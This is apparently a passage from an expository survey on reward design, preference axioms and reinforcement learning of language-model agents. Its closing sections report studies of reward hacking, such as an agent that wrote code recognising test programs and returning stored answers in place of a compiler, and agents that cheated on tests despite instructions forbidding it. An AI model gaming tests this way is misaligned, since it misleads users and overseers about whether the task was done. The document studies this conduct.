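Stock may hold more information than a goal needs. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) looks for the smallest memory that is enough. Two histories can share a memory if they end in the same state, the agent values each future plan the same after either one, and both conditions still hold after the same further steps are added to each. For the owner with a bill of 15 and jobs that earn 10 or 20, three memories are enough: earned nothing, earned 10, and earned at least 15. Stock would keep a separate number for every total above 15.

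Haskell proves that, under certain axioms, no smaller memory supports a step-by-step calculation of the agent's preferences. One axiom is that more consumption today is strictly better if the value of the future stays the same. The owner's all-or-nothing goal violates this axiom, although the rule for merging histories still makes sense for that goal. In the worst case no two histories merge, so the memory is as large as the history.

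### Several objectives

Suppose an agent has two days, can earn one point each day for either profit or safety, and wants the lower of its two expected scores to be as high as possible. Two profit points give scores of 2 and 0, two safety points give 0 and 2, and one of each gives 1 and 1, so the mixed plan is best. If a reward function gives v for each profit point and w for each safety point, the three plans earn 2v, 2w and v + w. The mixed plan's reward is the average of the other two, so no choice of v and w makes it the only best plan.

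Skalse and Abate proved that if a rule for combining several rewards has an equivalent Markov reward, then some weighted sum of the rewards also expresses it. So no Markov reward is equivalent to maximising the lowest score, counting how many targets the agent meets or obeying a limit, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy respects. They compare this result with a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities as the measure of a group's welfare.

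Ranking policies by the lower of two expected scores violates the independence axiom. Two profit points with no safety points is as bad as two safety points with no profit points, since the lower score is 0 in both cases. A coin toss between them is better than either, because both expected scores are 1. The designer can accept a weighted sum of the scores or optimise the original objective directly. Skalse and Abate suggest that when the objective is a smooth function of the expected scores, the agent can adjust its policy in small steps that improve the objective.

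Strict priorities violate only the continuity axiom. Suppose the owner will accept no increase in the chance of an injury for any amount of profit. One plan has a 1% chance of an injury and earns 1,000 if there is none. Another has a 0.9% chance of an injury and earns nothing. The owner chooses the second. A single reward could reproduce this choice by subtracting more than 990,000 for an injury, but with any fixed penalty, a profit of 1,000 would outweigh a small enough increase in risk.

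Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity utilities become lists of numbers, which the agent compares like words in a dictionary: the first number decides, and the second matters only if the first is tied. Shakerinava and colleagues extended this to sequences of events. With one "infinitely bad" outcome, two numbers are enough. The first, u₁, is the probability of staying safe minus 1, and the second, u₂, is the expected reward, counting nothing for unsafe histories. For an event e that is safe and doesn't end the process, followed by a sequence h,

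u(e·h) = (u₁(h), (1 + u₁(h))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(h)).

The factor 1 + u₁(h) is the probability that the rest of the history is safe, so a profit today counts only if no injury follows. If the discounts are all below 1, some deterministic policy that depends only on the state is best from every starting state. The corresponding result fails for constrained problems.

Strict priorities can be impractical. If running the machine carries any risk of injury and idling carries none, an owner who puts avoiding injury strictly first will never run it. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals which allow no trade-off may be uncommon. In a known system with finitely many states and actions, a large enough finite penalty gives the same best policy as strict priorities, so the list of numbers is most useful when the designer doesn't know the system in advance.

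### Values that the agent cannot compare

Completeness requires the agent to rank any two histories or be indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on incomparable values to question this requirement. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and the same may be true of a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose the owner can take a job that earns 6, or one that earns 2 and helps two people, and can't say which is better. An indifferent owner would prefer the first job if its pay rose to 7, but this owner may still be unable to say. One way to represent this is to let the value of helping a person be anything from 1 to 3, and to prefer a job only if it is better at every value in that range. The second job is then worth between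 4 and 8, so the first job is better at some values and worse at others, whether it pays 6 or 7.

This repair replaces the single reward with a range of rewards. Robert Aumann developed a utility theory that doesn't assume completeness in 1962. The agent still has to take one job or the other, and its preferences don't determine which. The designer must therefore add a rule for such cases or let the agent ask.

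### Goals about what is possible

Some goals concern what is possible rather than histories, so they fail Bowling and colleagues' first assumption. Skalse and Abate call them modal and give the example of always being able to return to the start, which an agent can satisfy without ever returning. Similarly, the owner may want the machine to stay repairable. Letting it develop a fault is harmless in a workshop with spare parts, but the same fault violates the goal in a workshop without them.

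Skalse and Abate show that, in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies as the modal goal does. No single reward does so in every environment, unless the goal only appears to depend on what is possible. The designer must therefore work out in advance which states the agent can return from, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent learn about its environment. The alternative is a reward that takes the transition probabilities as an input, but the agent would have to learn or estimate those probabilities.

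### The form of a reward and its meaning

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward functions to sentences. The numbers and the rule for adding them up are the form, and the preferences they express are the meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they express the same preferences, just as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event. In these terms, the theorems above are about how much a language can express. However, Abel and Ho overstate the 2021 result when they say it shows that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies without a suitable reward function. In an environment with one state and two actions, every set of acceptable policies has a suitable reward function.

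The distinction also explains why goals are easier to combine than behaviour. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat can reach a large cheese by going left or right, with a small blue cheese on one side and a small pink one on the other. Averaging the two routes may send the rat straight to the large cheese, so that it misses both small ones. Combining the goals before planning produces a route that collects all three.

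The meaning of a reward depends on whether it is taken to express preferences about policies or about histories. In the workshop, the original and shaped rewards from the discussion of inverse reinforcement learning express the same preferences about policies but different preferences about histories, because they rank a single day of repairing a faulty machine and a single day of idling it in opposite orders. This difference is why Bowling and colleagues, who start from preferences about histories, can recover a reward up to its scale, while an observer who sees only the owner's behaviour cannot.

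## Language models, from single answers to loops, from 2022

People who train language models also have to turn what someone wants into a number. A language model is a program that takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict existing text, without a reward. They then often add a stage of reinforcement learning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of this stage to InstructGPT in 2022.

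### One answer, one score

InstructGPT learned from human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the preferred ones score higher. It usually assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

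Answering a single prompt is a one-shot choice of the kind Wald studied. The prompt is the data, the answer is the action, and the trained model is a decision function that gives an answer for every prompt. But the preferences are those of the people who compared the answers.

A language model that uses tools can search a website or run a program, read the result and act again. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines preference training as an MDP of length 1 and the training of tool-using models as a POMDP.

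| Part | Preference training | Training an agent |
|---|---|---|
| States | one prompt, s₀ | world states sₜ, which the agent sees only through observations oₜ = O(sₜ) |
| Actions | text | text, and commands that query or change the world |
| Transitions | P(s₁ \| s₀, a) = 1, then the episode ends | sₜ₊₁ drawn from P(sₜ₊₁ \| sₜ, aₜ) |
| Reward | a single score r(a) | a reward for finishing the task, possibly smaller ones for progress, otherwise 0 |
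| Steps | T = 1 | T > 1 |
| Discount factor | γ = 1 | 0 < γ < 1 |
| Objective | the expected value of r(a) | the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) |

The definition on the right has the agent choose each action using only its current observation, whereas most agents also see earlier steps. It also requires discounting, but Yang and colleagues report that nearly all language models are trained without discounting (γ = 1).

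### A coding task, symbol by symbol

Suppose a shop's program gives the wrong delivery dates in leap years, and the owner asks an agent to fix it. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, a program that carries out the model's commands and adds the results to the model's text. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes such agents with a POMDP, which applies to this task as follows.

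| Symbol | Meaning | In the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| h₀ | starting context | the owner's request and a description of the tools |
| sₜ | hidden state | every file, setting and running process on the computer |
| aₜ | one agent step | some reasoning, then a command to search the files for "February" |
| oₜ | observation | the lines that the search prints |
| hₜ | context | h₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ |
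| T_max | limit on steps | 50, for example |
| r | terminal reward | the share of the final tests that the program passes |

Searching the files, like inspecting the machine in the workshop, gives information and changes nothing. Editing a line changes the hidden state, and running a test shows whether the edit worked. The computer may respond the same way every time, and *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes deterministic transitions. Feedback still helps because the model doesn't know what is in the files when it starts.

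Developers can set up such a task without listing its states. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) specifies an environment by a request, a set of tools and a scoring rule. The rule combines several checks on everything the agent did, and one forbidden command reduces the whole score to zero. That command may come long before the last step, so the final reward is Markov only if the state includes the log of past commands.

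### What counts as an action

In the coding example, an action is a whole step, even if it contains several commands. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Lightning*, define an action as one complete model output. Yang and colleagues define it as a single token, and their state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. With single-token actions, a 500-token answer takes 500 steps, so preference training is no longer an MDP of length 1.

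Policies rank the same under these descriptions if the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, but not with discounting. If γ is 0.999 per token, a final reward of 1 has a discounted value of 0.61 at the start of a 500-token answer and 0.14 at the start of a 2,000-token answer, which favors shorter answers. If the whole answer is one action, the same discount factor has no effect.

If each token counts as an action, each new state is the old text plus the token the model has just written. The model observes nothing from the outside world while it answers, so a single answer still isn't a loop with that world. Writing out its reasoning may help the model calculate, but it can't reveal what is in an unopened file.

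### What the context leaves out

In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, the model's context contains every step and every output. On long tasks, this can take too much computation. Yang and colleagues describe systems that cut off the oldest text, erase intermediate reasoning, or replace past steps with a model-written summary. The context is then an agent state in Dong and colleagues' sense, and how much performance the agent loses depends on which histories that state treats as the same. If the summary omits a failed edit to the calendar file, the agent may try the same edit again.

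An agent's success can depend heavily on its context size and the number of tool calls it is allowed. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that success on a set of programming tasks rose from 3% to 22% when the agent had a larger context and 40 tool calls instead of 10. Both limits changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

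### One reward for many steps

The coding agent receives a single numerical reward when it finishes, for perhaps dozens of steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a programming benchmark on which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps contributed to the reward.

The simplest methods give every step the same credit. In Xi and colleagues' formula, the model's adjustable numbers θ move in the direction

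E[ r(τ) Σ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ) ],

where τ is the whole attempt. The gradient ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ) is the change in θ that would make action aₖ more likely, and the reward of the whole attempt multiplies all of these changes equally.

A popular method called GRPO weights each of several attempts at the same task by subtracting their average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose one of four attempts fixes the dates and earns 1, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every step of the successful attempt gets a weight of 1.73 and every step of the others gets −0.58. Training therefore makes a pointless search in the successful attempt more likely and a sensible search in a failed attempt less likely.

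These errors tend to cancel over many attempts. Suppose half the attempts begin by running the failing test, and 60% of those succeed, compared with 20% of the rest. The average reward is 0.4, so before any division by the standard deviation, running the test first has an average weight of 0.2 and other first steps average −0.2. The method therefore favors running the test first, but it needs many attempts because the other steps in each one add noise. Luo, Zhang and colleagues also gave every call the same credit, and their agents improved steadily on database queries, question answering and arithmetic.

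Records of past attempts, however many, may not be enough to determine which steps helped. Zhang proves this with an example that can be pictured as a server with a hidden setting that is on half the time. In the records, the agent restarts the server exactly when the setting is on, and every attempt succeeds. A restart might be necessary when the setting is on and harmless when it is off. Always restarting would then succeed every time, and never restarting would succeed half the time. Or a restart might be unnecessary when the setting is on and fatal when it is off, in which case the two success rates would be reversed. The records are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether restarting helps or hurts. An experimenter can find out by saving the server's complete state and trying both actions from the same starting point.

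### Training with one attempt or five

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training on single answers with training on short loops in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on mathematics problems. One version gave a single answer and received a reward of 1 if it was right. The other could make up to five attempts, and after each wrong answer it received only a message to try again. Liu and colleagues counted a test problem as solved if any of five answers was right. The untrained model solved 52.3%, the model trained on single answers 79.7%, and the model trained on up to five attempts 88.5%. Four other small models also scored 5 to 11 percentage points higher on these problems with multi-attempt training than with single-answer training.

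After training on single answers, a model gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70% of the cases where it failed a problem five times. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1. Five independent attempts succeed 41% of the time, but a model that observes only "try again" after the wrong answer, and doesn't repeat it, succeeds by the second attempt.

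The gains did not always carry over to other subjects. When the same model trained on general-knowledge questions instead, five attempts raised its score on those questions from 38.3% to 44.2% but lowered its score on school arithmetic from 89.1% to 85.0%. In a test of multi-step tool use, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that a model trained only on multi-step examples scored 15.9, lower than the 20.2 of a model trained only on single-step examples. Each model was trained only once, and the paper suggests that poor examples may have held back the multi-step model.

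### Better recovery without better steps

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked where the benefit of multi-turn training comes from. They compared a model before and after training by putting both versions in the same situations and sampling 16 actions from each. One task was a grid game called FrozenLake, where backward induction gives the exact value of every move. The other was programming, where they scored each step by the tests its code passed.

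The trained model's actions were better in only 42.8% of the game situations and 46.8% of the programming ones. When the experimenters inserted a mistake just before the comparison, the figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. Starting from the same mistakes, the trained model completed 51.3% of the games and 38.5% of the programming tasks, while the original completed 38.6% and 22.9%. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097. The trained model's advantage shrank when the agent had few turns, and on some tasks it disappeared.

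The reward applied only to complete attempts, so training could favour a weak first step followed by a good repair. This is a problem when an action, such as deleting a database, can't be undone. The step scores may be slightly unfair to the trained model, though, because the exact values in the game assume perfect play afterwards, and a player likely to make mistakes later may do better with a safer move.

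### Values that the choices do not use

An agent may choose badly because it can't tell which action is better, or because it can tell but doesn't use that information. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested this in three language models of up to 32 billion parameters. The models had to cross a grid of 25 squares while seeing only the neighbouring ones in one task, and find products in a simulated online shop in the other.

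The experimenters recorded the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes between reading its context and choosing an action. They then fitted a probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict which action was better. On the grid, an action's value depended on the shortest known route to the goal. In the shop, it was the average reward over 40 simulated continuations.

| Task | Probe right, choice wrong | Probe wrong, choice right |
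|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34.2–58.3% of states | 0.1–1.8% |
| Shop | 39.8–43.9% | 8.3–12.7% |

The experimenters trained the probe on correct values, so its success shows that the activations contain enough information to rank the actions, but not that the model itself calculates a ranking. Changing the activations gives some further evidence. Pushing them in the direction that the probe reads had little consistent effect, but pushing them along a direction learned from natural differences in value changed the models' choices. On the grid, this raised the smallest model's success rate from 14% to 30%. In the shop, it raised the largest model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452. Part of this gain came from the probe, which picked the action to push towards.

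Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, found a similar gap without looking inside the models. They asked 18 systems to choose the next action in 19,663 situations and, separately, to answer factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked. For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system answered every factual question correctly. Some of these errors may reflect missing knowledge, because the questions didn't always cover everything the decision required. In situations built so that the facts determined the action, several models still chose wrongly, while a short program that combined the models' own answers chose correctly at least 96% of the time.

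### Passing the tests without doing the task

The coding agent's reward is a test score, which may not match what the owner wants. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this mismatch on 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see and repeatedly run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, and a hidden test might do both in a single query. The written instructions already required such combinations to work.

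Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden test scores grew with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. In one run, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a computer, instead wrote 2,900 lines that recognised the test programs and looked up stored answers.

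Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it is probably ordinary failure. An agent may honestly try to build a database and get the combinations wrong, and weaker models did have larger gaps. The compiler is a much clearer case, since a table of stored answers can't translate a new program.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that models deliberately cheated by exploiting a flaw in their tasks between 0% and 13.9% of the time, depending on the model.

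### Is such a system a reward maximiser?

"Reward maximiser" is roughly right as a description of training, since Xi and colleagues' formula moves the model towards higher expected reward. But training stops long before it reaches a maximum, and many methods also penalise the model for moving too far from an earlier version. The result depends on the reward, that earlier version and the actions the model happened to try.

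A reward for the final result doesn't specify how the agent should reach it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, every way of completing the task earned the same reward, and the model learned one that relied on repairing mistakes. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the role of the reward function when they write that it fundamentally dictates the policy's behaviour during training.

The phrase means very little as a description of behaviour after training until someone names the reward, because any fixed way of acting maximises some reward, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's example showed. Naming the training reward gives the claim content, but a model in ordinary use usually receives no such reward. Zhao and colleagues' agents received test results as observations, and the visible tests were a target for that task rather than the reward used to train the models. The false compiler is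 consistent with a habit of seeking high scores that the model learned in training, but also with an overly literal reading of the instructions.

An experiment can help separate these explanations by making the instructions conflict with the score. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write code, and a submission was accepted only if it passed the visible tests, one of which was faulty. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing special cases for them, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An honest agent therefore couldn't get its submission accepted. Because the instructions ruled out cheating, an agent that cheated wasn't reading them too literally, so a habit of seeking high scores becomes a more likely explanation. Where the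 experimenters had planted a teammate, the agent might also have been imitating it.
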